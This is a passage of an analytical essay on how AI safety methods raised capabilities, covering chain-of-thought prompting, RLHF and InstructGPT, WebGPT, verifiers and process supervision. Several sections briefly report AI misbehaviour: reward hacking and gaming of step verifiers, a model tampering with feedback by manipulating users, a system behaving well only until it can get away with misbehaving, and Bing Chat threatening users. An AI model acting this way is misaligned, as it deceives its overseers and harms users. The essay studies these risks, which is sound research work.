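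Gwern suggests that writing out steps makes small models worse because they fail to grasp from the prompt what they are supposed to do, and because they make too many errors per step for the procedure to help. The effect of these errors follows from the formula pⁿ, the chance of getting n steps right in a row when each is right with probability p. Suppose a model guesses the answer to a five-step problem correctly 4% of the time. If it writes out the steps instead, it must get each step right about 53% of the time to match its guesses, because 0.53⁵ is about 4%. Below that, writing out the steps lowers its score. At about 89% per step, the same model would solve about 57% of such problems, which is PaLM's score.

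Standard prompts also made larger models look less promising than they were. As PaLM grew almost seventyfold, its score rose from 4% to 18% with the standard prompt and from 4% to 57% with written steps. Anyone who tracked progress with standard prompts saw little improvement and had little reason to expect much from the next model on this kind of problem.

### Whether the jump is an artefact

The same arithmetic is behind a dispute over whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the suddenness often comes from how researchers score answers. Under exact matching, an answer with one wrong digit scores zero. If a model's reliability per step rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in increments of 0.1, its success rate on five-step problems goes from 3% to 8%, 17%, 33% and 59%. The first increment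 adds under five percentage points and the last adds 26. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic with partial credit, the jumps turned into gradual improvement. They also made image-recognition networks seem to acquire abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough measure.

This is a good objection to calling 100 billion parameters a threshold at which a new ability suddenly appears, but a weaker one to the view that the technique needed large models. Both columns in the table use the same measure, so the scoring can't have created the 39-point difference between PaLM's two prompts. A partly correct answer is also no use to someone who wants to know how many boxes the bakery fills. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time isn't worth prompting this way, whether it reached that accuracy gradually or suddenly.

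The dispute matters more for what people could have foreseen. If reliability per step rises smoothly with model size, someone who had measured it on GPT-2 and the smaller GPT-3 models might have predicted roughly how large a model had to be before written steps would help. Gwern notes that nobody predicted the effect, and that users discovered it by experiment after the model came out. This seems to conflict with Christiano's account of discussions inside OpenAI, but people can discuss an idea without being able to say how large a model it needs.

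### Small models can be taught

Models can also be trained to write out their reasoning, and training mostly removes the size requirement. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on GSM8K solutions. It solved 20.6% of the test problems when it wrote out the full solution, and 5.2% when they trained it to give only the final answer. They published this three months before Wei and colleagues' paper, and their model was smaller than several that got no benefit from the chain-of-thought prompt.

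A large model can also supply the training examples. In *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason*, Magister, Mallinson and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter model from Google's T5 family on chains of thought that PaLM had written. The smaller model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from about 8% to 22%, which was still well short of what PaLM achieved with eight examples in its prompt.

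In Kurtulush's experiment, written steps added more than 60 points even for a newer 7-billion-parameter model, which is smaller than the LaMDA model that the technique made worse in 2022. By the time of that experiment, developers routinely included worked reasoning in their training data. A model trained on many worked solutions doesn't have to infer the procedure from a prompt, and it makes fewer mistakes in each step.

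So the models of 2020 to 2022 were large enough to pick up the procedure without being trained on it. When Google released the first T5 models in 2019, a group that believed in written reasoning could have paid people to write several thousand solutions and fine-tuned a model on them that year, for far less than GPT-3 cost to train. They would probably have got a mediocre solver of word problems. Before GPT-3, then, the bottleneck for that modest gain was the idea, or enough faith in it to pay for the data, but the large gain from only eight examples required larger models.

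### Finding the idea, spreading it and exploiting it

The phrase "waiting for an idea" covers delays of very different lengths. People found the prompting technique at most two months after it became feasible. GPT-3 was more than ten times larger than any earlier language model of its kind, and the results for small models suggest that its predecessors probably would not have responded to such a prompt. Several people then found the technique almost at once, and some at OpenAI had apparently thought of it beforehand, so it is hard to imagine the search going much faster.

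The idea took about eighteen months to spread, from July 2020 to January 2022, and people disagree about why. In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, argued that the idea stayed within a small circle around AI Dungeon for a few years, that laboratories began training models on chains of thought once it became public, and that the gap "drastically slowed down progress". Its practical lesson for safety researchers was that publishing a way to get more out of existing models speeds up the whole field.

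"A few years" overstates the delay. A commenter on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* also rejected the explanation, writing that the technique became popular at about the time models became good enough to use it, that people inside the laboratories had discussed it many times, and that anyone who wants a language model to do mathematics tries it. On this view, the delay had almost no effect on the pace of AI development.

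Christiano similarly thinks the idea failed to spread because few people had access to GPT-3 and because the technique didn't yet work very well.

There is fairly strong evidence that chain of thought performed poorly on early models. The LessWrong experiment needed patience, luck and a human to carry numbers between two copies of the model, and readers struggled to repeat it. Kojima and colleagues' results with the original GPT-3 suggest that better wording would have helped only to a limited extent. Even LaMDA, with 137 billion parameters, solved just one GSM8K problem in seven when it wrote out its steps. A researcher who tried chain of thought in 2020 and saw it fail most of the time could reasonably have given up on it.

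Limited access explains less of the delay. OpenAI kept a waiting list until November 2021, which must have shut out many academics. But people could also use GPT-3 through the game AI Dungeon, whose Dragon setting cost about $6 a week, according to a reader quoted in Marginal Revolution's *GPT 3 etc* (2020). One player in the LessWrong discussion suspected that the game ran a weaker version of the model, but it was good enough for people to discover the technique. The researchers who later made the idea famous worked at Google and could test it on the company's own large models.

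The effects of publicity and model quality are hard to separate because both changed within a few months. The chain-of-thought paper, OpenAI's improved GPT-3, PaLM, and the paper by Kojima and colleagues all came out between January and May 2022. Rapid uptake after that fits either explanation. Some information had already spread widely before these releases. Gwern's warning about failed prompts got nearly 100,000 views on Twitter, though it was general advice and didn't mention written steps.

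Neither side gives much weight to the lack of a good demonstration. GSM8K, the benchmark on which the gain is best known, didn't exist until October 2021. Older sets of word problems, such as MultiArith, were available, so someone could have run a convincing test in 2020, but apparently nobody published one. A table in which a score triples would have been harder to dismiss than a screenshot of a game character doing sums. Christiano's explanation probably accounts for more of the eighteen months than Conjecture's does, mainly because people had less to publicise with the GPT-3 of 2020. Even so, a careful measurement on that model would have shown a real gain a year or more before anyone reported one.

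The longest delay was between chain of thought becoming known and being fully exploited. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues published *STaR* in March 2022, two months after Wei and colleagues' chain-of-thought paper. They had a model write chains of thought, kept those that led to correct answers, and trained the model on them. Gwern describes training on this kind of data as standard by 2023. But the first reasoning models came only in September 2024, 32 months after Wei and colleagues' paper.

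When Conjecture argued in February 2023 that training on chains of thought had greatly improved models, the commenter asked what the improvement was and noted that ChatGPT and two well-known programming models weren't trained that way. Conjecture's main public example was PaLM, whose gains on word problems had come from the prompt alone, so the commenter had the stronger argument at the time. Reasoning models later showed that Conjecture was right about how much such training could add, but they don't show that earlier publicity would have produced them as much as eighteen months sooner. The original GPT-3 seldom completed a long chain of thought without a mistake, so reinforcement learning would have had few successes to reinforce.

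## Instruction following trained from human feedback

In 2022, the prompt "Let's think step by step" greatly improved the answers of a GPT-3 model that OpenAI had already trained to follow instructions. That training was one of the largest cheap improvements of the period. The method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), came from researchers who wanted to make AI systems safer. After ChatGPT appeared, people began to argue about how much those researchers had sped up AI development.

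### Answering a question with more questions

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) introduced models called InstructGPT. One of its example prompts asked the models to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 produced four similar requests, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution, while InstructGPT began to explain the moon landing.

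GPT-3's output is a reasonable prediction, since a line like that on the web is often part of a list of exercises. Jan Leike, who headed alignment research at OpenAI, told Axios (*An AI to follow instructions*, 2022) that predicting the next word is "very different" from doing the task a user wants.

Even without this training, models often had the ability to answer. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3 what a list in a short program was for. On one attempt it wrote four multiple-choice options and stopped, but on others it answered the question about half the time. John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who led the creation of ChatGPT, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that getting good answers from base models took a very good prompt with some examples.

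### Demonstrations and comparisons

OpenAI wanted to train on instructions from customers, but customers seldom gave GPT-3 plain instructions, presumably because it handled them badly. Contractors therefore made some up, and OpenAI trained an early model on their work, put it online in January 2021, and collected what people typed into it. About 40 contractors labelled data for the final models.

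People first wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to predict those responses token by token, much as in pretraining. This is supervised fine-tuning, a form of imitation learning. Its drawback is that a person has to write every example. Judging a response is usually quicker than writing one, and people can often recognise a better answer than they could write themselves.

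The next stage therefore used judgements. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine responses, most of them written by the fine-tuned model. Nine ranked responses give 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. OpenAI used the pairs to train a reward model, a 6-billion-parameter network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Its loss is

loss(θ) = −1/(K choose 2) · E[ log σ( r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l) ) ]

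Here x is the prompt, y_w is the response the contractor preferred, and y_l is the one ranked lower. The reward model, with parameters θ, gives response y the score r_θ(x, y). The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. E is an average over the contractors' comparisons, K is the number of responses ranked together, and K choose 2 is the number of pairs they form. Dividing by the number of pairs keeps prompts with more pairs from counting more.

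The difference between two scores determines the predicted probability that the contractor preferred one response to the other. If the scores are equal, each response gets 50%, and if one is higher by 2, that response gets 88%. The loss is then 0.13 if the contractor did prefer it and 2.13 if not. Training adjusts θ to lower the average loss. Because the loss depends only on differences between scores, OpenAI shifted all the scores so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero.

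The contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. The reward models that Ouyang and colleagues tested correctly predicted 72% of the choices made by contractors whose data they were trained on, and 70% of those made by other contractors. Such a model therefore predicts a contractor's preferences almost as well as another contractor would, and costs much less to use.

### Training against the reward model

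In the final stage, the fine-tuned model wrote responses to about 31,000 customer prompts, and the reward model scored them. No person looked at these responses. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then adjusted the model to make high-scoring responses more probable. The full objective, which training tries to make as large as possible, is

objective(φ) = E[ r_θ(x, y) − β log( π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ) ] + γ E[ log π_RL(x) ]

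The parameters being trained are φ. π_RL(y|x) is the probability that the current model assigns to response y after prompt x, and π_SFT(y|x) is the probability that the model assigned to it at the end of supervised fine-tuning. The first average is over customer prompts and the current model's responses to them.

The term with β penalizes drift from the starting model. If training has made a response about 7.4 times as probable, the logarithm is 2 and the response's score falls by 2β. Averaged over responses, this logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Without a penalty, the model could drift towards odd text that the reward model overrates, since the reward model has learned only from the kinds of response that contractors ranked. A larger β discourages such drift more strongly but also limits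 how much the model can improve.

The last term adds back some pretraining. It averages log π_RL(x), which is higher when the model predicts passage x well, over passages from GPT-3's original training data. The coefficient γ sets the term's weight. OpenAI added the term because models trained without it (γ = 0) got worse at several standard tests. "InstructGPT" normally refers to the version trained with it.

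The model learns contractors' habits as well as their judgements. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict it and listed several possibilities. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened because they had told contractors to reward humility about what one knows.

### A small model that people preferred

Contractors preferred responses from InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. GPT-3 did better with a few-shot prompt designed to make it follow instructions, but contractors still preferred InstructGPT in 71% of those comparisons. Other contractors, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

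The training took little compute. Ouyang and colleagues report that supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and the reinforcement learning took 60, which are 0.13% and 1.6% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. (One petaflop/s-day is about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.) These figures leave out the contractors' labour.

This comparison measures how much people liked the responses to the sort of prompts OpenAI's customers wrote, over half of which asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming. It does not show a compute-equivalent gain of a hundredfold or more. People will often prefer a small model that attempts the task to a large one that strays from it, even if the large one knows more.

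Scores on standard benchmarks improved much less. Reinforcement learning without the pretraining term lowered scores on SQuAD and DROP (reading comprehension), HellaSwag (choosing the sensible continuation of a passage) and French-to-English translation. Adding the pretraining term reduced all of these losses and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, but InstructGPT still scored below GPT-3 on the other three. Ouyang and colleagues call such losses an alignment tax and worry that a high one would tempt developers to leave their models unaligned.

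The safety results were mixed as well. On tasks that had to rely only on supplied text, such as summarising, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of responses, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It did no better than GPT-3 on two tests of social bias. It produced about 25% fewer toxic responses than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but had no advantage without that instruction. Because it followed instructions better, it was also much more toxic than GPT-3 when told to be toxic.

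OpenAI describes the training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that prompts could not easily bring out. The best evidence for this is that InstructGPT could follow instructions in French and answer questions about programs, even though more than 96% of the data for this training was in English and very little of it concerned code. The model is very unlikely to have learned French from about 13,000 demonstrations that were nearly all in English.

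### From alignment theory to a product

Christiano says he first wrote about the idea in 2015. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people, perhaps with AI help, rate its actions by their expected consequences, and to train the system towards highly rated actions. He expected simple versions to fail eventually, because consequences are hard to judge and a system might behave well only until it could get away with behaving badly.

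He was most interested in schemes to repair these faults, such as having AI systems help people evaluate other systems. But before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so few of them cared how it might fail later. He worked on the basic version partly to answer that objection.

Christiano joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. He considered using artificial feedback in his first experiment, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use feedback from real people. Human feedback worked surprisingly well on video games and simulated robots. A trial on language models that summer, before transformers were available, did not look worth scaling up. Geoffrey Irving built a larger team in 2018. He wanted to go on to a scheme in which AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge.

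The team's first language-model results came in 2019, in OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning GPT-2 from Human Preferences*. The paper's stated motive was to bring safety techniques closer to "machines talking to humans". In an early example of a model learning the wrong thing, the model learned to copy whole sentences from the article, because labellers who had been told to check summaries for accuracy came to prefer copied sentences. Christiano took over the team when Irving left, and by 2020 its work on summaries seemed ready for production. Ryan Lowe led the effort that became InstructGPT, which applied this work to OpenAI's products.

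Researchers outside AI safety were also training models with human feedback. Ouyang and colleagues cite earlier uses of it as a reward in dialogue, translation and story generation, several from 2018 and 2019. The alignment team's contribution was to apply the method to very large general-purpose models and to keep working on it for years before it proved useful.

### What ChatGPT owed to RLHF

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. The bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January. That month, Christiano published a defence of his work, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, challenged it in the comments.

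Christiano argued that RLHF wasn't yet important commercially, because imitation learning worked nearly as well and cruder fixes could make up much of the difference. He also argued that others were more certain to adopt the method as it became more valuable, so holding back would only have let an overhang build up. He later added a "wild guess" that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had made powerful AI arrive perhaps a few days sooner.

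Habryka was baffled by this. He thought RLHF was approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, which had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated ChatGPT's effect at around $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities and attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF. He doubted that others would have stepped in, because the only other laboratory he knew of with a comparable training pipeline was Anthropic, whose staff had largely come from the same group.

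Habryka's description of ChatGPT was factually wrong. According to OpenAI's launch announcement (2022), ChatGPT started from a model in the GPT-3.5 series that had finished training early that year. Before any reinforcement learning, OpenAI fine-tuned it on conversations in which people wrote both the user's and the assistant's parts. Anyone could use ChatGPT for free in a chat window. Christiano thought these differences, together with the public's failure to notice how far language models had come since 2020, mattered more than RLHF. He thought supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect, and that GPT-4 would soon have made people notice the progress anyway.

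Heaven (2023) interviewed four of the people who made ChatGPT for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*. Leike pointed out that the same basic models had been available to developers for almost a year. Schulman said that ChatGPT's scores on standard benchmarks didn't differ substantially from its predecessors', and Liam Fedus said that the conversational data had a big positive effect. Heaven still called RLHF ChatGPT's "secret sauce", and Leike called the better fit to what people want "amazing progress".

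Habryka's better argument was about preventing chatbots from embarrassing their makers, as earlier ones had. He thought this would be far harder with written examples than with a reward. In February 2023 he found an apparent natural experiment in Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened and insulted some of its users. Gwern had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF, and Habryka concluded that the next best method produced a chatbot nobody could sell. Someone in the thread replied that Microsoft had done the supervised training badly, since Bing Chat repeated itself in ways that older models trained without RLHF did not. The episode is weak evidence because we have only a guess about how Microsoft trained the model.

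Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about money than it first seemed. Habryka was counting all investment in AI, which he put at $200–500 billion for 2023, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%. Christiano, who had called the figure totally unreasonable, said he could probably accept it on that definition. He estimated that cancelling the ChatGPT release would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks, because he thought the new money would go disproportionately to companies aiming at human-level AI and beyond.

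These figures are for the whole release, while Christiano's estimate of a few days is for his own earlier research, so the two men's best-known numbers do not directly contradict each other. They still disagree about how much of ChatGPT's success was due to RLHF, and how long it would have taken someone else to build the same thing. On the second point, Christiano was sure that Schulman would have done this or something equally good. Habryka thought that Schulman cared about safety and might have stayed away from the work if someone had argued forcefully enough that it would speed up commercialisation.

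### How much preferences add to imitation

The claim that imitation works nearly as well can be roughly checked. Ouyang and colleagues used their 175-billion-parameter model with supervised fine-tuning alone as the baseline for their ratings, and contractors preferred InstructGPT to it 73% of the time, a larger margin than "nearly as well" suggests. But this baseline imitated only what people had written. A stronger kind of imitation also trains the model on those of its own responses that people rated highest.

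In 2022 OpenAI sold a model of that stronger kind, called davinci-002. On 28 November, within days of ChatGPT's release, it released davinci-003, which added reinforcement learning. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* compared the two on sorting 250 restaurant and shop reviews into positive, negative and neutral. With four solved examples in the prompt, davinci-003 was slightly less accurate than davinci-002, at 87.2% against 91.6%. With no examples, davinci-003 scored more than 30% higher than davinci-002, which brought it level with davinci-002's score with examples. On this task, reinforcement learning seems to have replaced the examples without raising the model's best accuracy.

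In the same tests, davinci-003 was much better than davinci-002 at rhyme and metre, but wordier. Its one-sentence summaries averaged 42 words, compared with 23 for davinci-002. Scale AI had supplied the human feedback for davinci-003, so it had an interest in a good result, and OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models. One developer who worked with the models most days saw a large improvement from the original GPT-3 to davinci-002 and a much less clear one from davinci-002 to davinci-003. Another person found ChatGPT clearly better at conversation than davinci-002.

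Schulman later took a position between the two camps. Patel asked him whether outsiders could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Schulman thought that if GPT-3.5 had been available there, they could have come "pretty close" without reinforcement learning, but a single round of training on human-written answers would not have been enough. They would have needed several rounds in which people edited the model's own outputs, which he said begins to resemble reinforcement learning. So Christiano was probably right that the PPO algorithm wasn't essential, but the good substitutes still needed people to judge or correct what the model wrote, which is much of what the alignment researchers had spent those years learning to do.

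Later evidence shows more clearly which training stages developers chose than how much each stage contributed. Schulman told Patel that GPT-4 had improved by about 100 Elo points since its release, and that most of the gain came from post-training of all kinds. Elo is a rating based on head-to-head comparisons, and a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of them. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes how openly published recipes of 2024 kept a preference stage between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. Many used direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from ranked pairs without a separate reward model. Closed recipes of that year used many stages of RLHF. By 2025, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning had become the central part of post-training.

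Base models are also becoming more flexible, according to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 1*, through better data mixtures and an extra training stage between pretraining and post-training. A base model from 2026 may therefore need less help to answer a question than GPT-3 did.

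## Truthfulness and oversight methods that also raised performance

RLHF trains a model towards what its judges prefer, so the judges' mistakes also affect what it learns. A contractor who can't tell whether an answer is true may reward one that only sounds true. Safety researchers expected this problem to get worse as models took on questions whose answers are hard for people to check. Some of the methods they developed in response also improved models' performance, as did a closely related method with no stated safety purpose.

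### Sources for the judges

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, trained GPT-3 to browse the web and cite what it found. They credit Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano with suggesting the project, and Dario Amodei with suggesting work on factual errors. They required citations to help people judge the answers. Checking a claim from scratch can take expertise and a lot of research. Judges can much more easily check whether a quoted passage supports the claim, and they are more likely to agree.

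The browser worked entirely in text. At each turn, a program gave the model the question, part of the current web page and a summary of its progress. The model replied with a command, such as searching Bing, following a link, scrolling or quoting a passage. The program carried out the command and called the model again with a fresh prompt, so the model had no memory beyond the summary. After at most 100 commands, the model wrote an answer based on the passages it had quoted. The system was a language-model agent built more than a year before such agents became popular.

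GPT-3 couldn't use the browser's commands without training, so people first answered about 6,000 questions with the same commands, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Judges then compared about 21,500 pairs of model-written answers, and the researchers trained a reward model on around 16,000 of these comparisons.

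After the browsing model was trained against the reward model with reinforcement learning, judges preferred its answers to those from plain imitation 58% of the time. When the imitation model instead wrote 64 answers, judges preferred the one the reward model scored highest to plain imitation 68% of the time. Combining the two methods was hardly better than choosing among 64 answers alone.

Judges preferred the best version's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. With citations removed, new judges preferred them to the most popular Reddit answers 69% of the time, compared with 23% for the best earlier system. By a rough trend estimate, going from 760 million to 175 billion parameters improved the imitation model about as much as choosing among 64 answers improved its largest version.

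WebGPT also gave more truthful answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck, while WebGPT answered that you might cut yourself. WebGPT's answers were true 75% of the time and both true and informative 54% of the time, better than GPT-3 but worse than people. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose with model size for WebGPT but not for GPT-3.

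The citations also created new problems. This kind of training rewards a model for picking sources that judges will find convincing, even if they don't reflect the evidence fairly, and citations make wrong answers look more authoritative. WebGPT answered one TruthfulQA question by saying that the power of thought can make a wish come true. Nakano and colleagues also considered the danger of web access, since a model that could fill in forms might edit Wikipedia to create a source for its answer. Their browser only let the model run searches and follow existing links, and they argued that developers of more capable models should have to meet a higher standard of proof before connecting them to the web.

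None of these comparisons separates the benefit of citations from the benefit of searching the web or choosing among 64 answers, so the safety idea that led researchers to build the system may not explain why it did so well.

### Choosing among a hundred solutions

When problems have known answers, developers can train a model to judge solutions without human ratings. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) briefly fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on about 7,500 GSM8K problems with written solutions. They then had it write 100 new solutions to each problem and labelled each solution by whether its final number was correct, which produced about 750,000 labelled solutions with no further human work. They trained a verifier to predict these labels and used it to pick the highest-scoring of 100 new solutions to each test problem.

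The improvement was about as large as that from a 30-fold increase in model size. On a sample of the problems, the best system scored 55% and a small group of 9- to 12-year-olds scored 60%. Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated from fine-tuning alone and estimated that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters, about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3, to solve 80% of the problems. In Kurtulush's experiment, a model with 32 billion parameters solved more than 80% by writing out its steps. The estimate is therefore mainly an example of how badly such trends can predict the effect of new techniques.

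The verifier was far from reliable. Accuracy rose as the number of solutions it chose among increased to about 400, and then fell. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier mistakenly rates highly. They also found that a large solver with a small verifier did much better than a small solver with a large verifier, which suggests that the verifier often relied on superficial signs of a good solution.

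The verifier method resembles safety research in that it involves an imperfect overseer and a model whose work can fool it, but OpenAI didn't mention safety or alignment when announcing it. The company said only that models must learn to recognise their mistakes to match people at complex logic. Earlier work on similar methods also had other aims. In 2020, Nichols and colleagues trained a model to choose among continuations of a story, and another group was applying a similar idea to word problems at the same time as Cobbe and colleagues. Six of the twelve people on the verifier paper, including Cobbe and Schulman, also worked on WebGPT, so it is hard to divide them into safety researchers and capability researchers.

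### Rewarding the steps

Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final answer, so a verifier trained this way treats a solution as correct even if it reached the right number through bad reasoning. In process supervision, people judge each step or supply the steps for the model to imitate.

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) gave safety reasons for preferring process supervision. Rewarding results can produce strategies that people don't understand, and it can encourage a system to tamper with its own feedback. For example, an assistant rewarded for its users' overall satisfaction could benefit from nudging them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rate each action on its own merits, a later change in their preferences doesn't raise the reward for the action that caused it.

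The DeepMind researchers compared the two approaches on GSM8K using a 70-billion-parameter model. One version learned to imitate written solutions, so every step was supervised. Another learned from those of its own solutions that reached the right final answer, as in *STaR*. They then sampled 96 solutions per problem and chose one by taking the most common answer or with the help of a verifier. They trained one verifier on final answers and another on human labels for the steps of 1,560 solutions. Annotators also looked for mistakes in solutions that reached the right answer.

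| Training | How the system chose an answer | Wrong final answers | Flawed reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating written solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Rewarding final answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating written solutions | Verifier trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating written solutions | Verifier trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |
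| Rewarding final answers | Verifier trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |

The two kinds of training gave similar final-answer accuracy, and rewarding final answers needed only one to four tokens of human-supplied data per question instead of hundreds. But the model trained on final answers produced flawed reasoning more often. One of its solutions gave the correct number of face masks for two days, 12, after stating that "there are 2 days in a day". The rates of flawed reasoning are approximate because annotators often disagreed. The 19.8% figure would be 7.9% if it counted only solutions that both annotators marked as flawed, and 31.7% if it counted solutions that at least one did.

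The verifier trained on final answers judged steps fairly well. On held-out solutions, its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels, the kind it was trained on, only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model can learn to spot a bad step more easily than it can work out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad steps rarely lead to right answers. In other domains, a model might earn a high rating by manipulating the user.

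Six months later, OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) reported a clear gain in accuracy as well. It used models built from GPT-4 and a harder set of problems called MATH. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. The verifier learned to estimate the probability that each step was correct, and multiplied these probabilities to score the whole solution. The same pⁿ arithmetic explains why chain-of-thought prompting helps on long problems.

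To make good use of the labellers' time, the researchers mostly showed them solutions that the current verifier rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. Each of these solutions therefore contained a mistake that the verifier had missed. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions in a similar way made the labels about 2.6 times as useful as choosing at random.

When the system chose among 1,860 solutions per problem, it solved 78.2% of 500 test problems with the process-supervised verifier, 72.4% with the outcome-supervised verifier, and 69.6% with a majority vote. On more than 200 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the scores were 72.9%, 63.8% and 61.3%, respectively.

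The two verifiers were trained on different solutions, so these scores alone don't show that step labels are better. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained smaller verifiers on identical solutions, labeled by the large process-supervised verifier. Those trained on step labels did better at every amount of data. Lightman's group thinks Uesato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy because they had so few step labels. Most attempts at a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so learning that the final answer is wrong adds little information, while a step label shows where the error is.

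In *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), OpenAI described the better performance as a negative alignment tax, at least in mathematics, and hoped it would encourage developers to adopt the method. A reader objected in the LessWrong discussion of the post that the experiments had improved capabilities and hadn't tested the method's use for safety. The criticism is fair, because Lightman and colleagues used the verifiers only to choose among solutions and never trained the model that wrote the solutions to satisfy a verifier. Their evidence supports the claim about performance, but they didn't test the claim that process supervision makes models safer.

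Later work weakened both claims somewhat. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings by Zheng and colleagues that existing step verifiers typically do poorly on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and worse than language models prompted to criticise each step. According to *VeriGate* (2026), models trained directly against a step verifier can exploit its flaws without reasoning any better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) similarly argues that learned judges of steps let models game the reward again, which checkable final answers had prevented.

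Developers have also found cheaper ways to label steps. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes methods that rate a step by how often continuations from it reach the right answer, but its own labels come from the proof checker Lean. The main safety argument for process supervision was that humans endorse the steps it rewards, and they may not endorse a step that is rewarded for leading to the right answer. A Lean label at least shows that a step is logically valid.

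### Dividing up problems before it became a prompt

Alignment researchers had proposed breaking hard tasks into readable steps years before anyone used this to improve GPT-3's arithmetic. In 2023 Christiano said that a post he wrote in early 2015 had described language-model agents in essentially the form that now seemed most plausible to him. His 2016 scheme for dividing up problems was the bootstrapping protocol in a proposal called ALBA. The code for ALBA used placeholders for the powerful learning algorithms it needed, since nobody had suitable ones.

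In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) developed the idea into iterated amplification, a method meant to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for a person to demonstrate or judge. It builds the training signal from solutions to easier subproblems. They tested the method on algorithmic tasks.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines the central step in terms of Amp(M), a procedure in which a person answers a question with access to a model M. In the simplest version, developers repeatedly train M to imitate Amp(M). For the question about the bakery that packs its unsold rolls in boxes, the person might ask M for 24 × 5, then for 120 − 87, and then how many boxes of 11 can be filled from 33. Training teaches M to answer the whole question directly. The person can then use the improved M to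 help with larger problems that include the bakery question as one part.

This closely resembles chain-of-thought prompting followed by training on the results, but Christiano and colleagues needed a way to supervise answers that nobody could check directly, whereas Wei and colleagues wanted existing models to solve more problems. The resemblance also doesn't show that one led to the other. Ling and colleagues were training networks on written explanations to solve algebra problems in 2017, and AI Dungeon players found the prompting technique in 2020 by experimenting with the game.

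The evidence of influence is better for process supervision. In a 2022 post for the research group Ought, Stuhlmüller and Byun argued that developers should supervise process rather than outcomes. Uesato and colleagues cite the post as a source of the distinction, and Lightman and colleagues cite it for the claim that process supervision is inherently safer. Nakano and colleagues thank Stuhlmüller for discussions about WebGPT and describe iterated amplification as one of several ways to get a model to help with its own evaluation.

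### Why safety work and capability gains overlap

At least four mechanisms connect the two, and they predict capability gains in different circumstances.

When a model doesn't use what it knows, it is both misaligned and underperforming. GPT-3 could often explain things but responded to requests by writing more requests, and it repeated superstitions because its training rewarded it for predicting what people write. Fixing this should raise performance when the model has knowledge that ordinary use doesn't bring out. It doesn't help when the model lacks the knowledge, or when safety means withholding something, as in training a model to refuse dangerous requests. Truthfulness can also involve withholding answers. With a prompt that encouraged caution, GPT-3 replied "I have no comment" to 49% of TruthfulQA questions, which is truthful but of little use.

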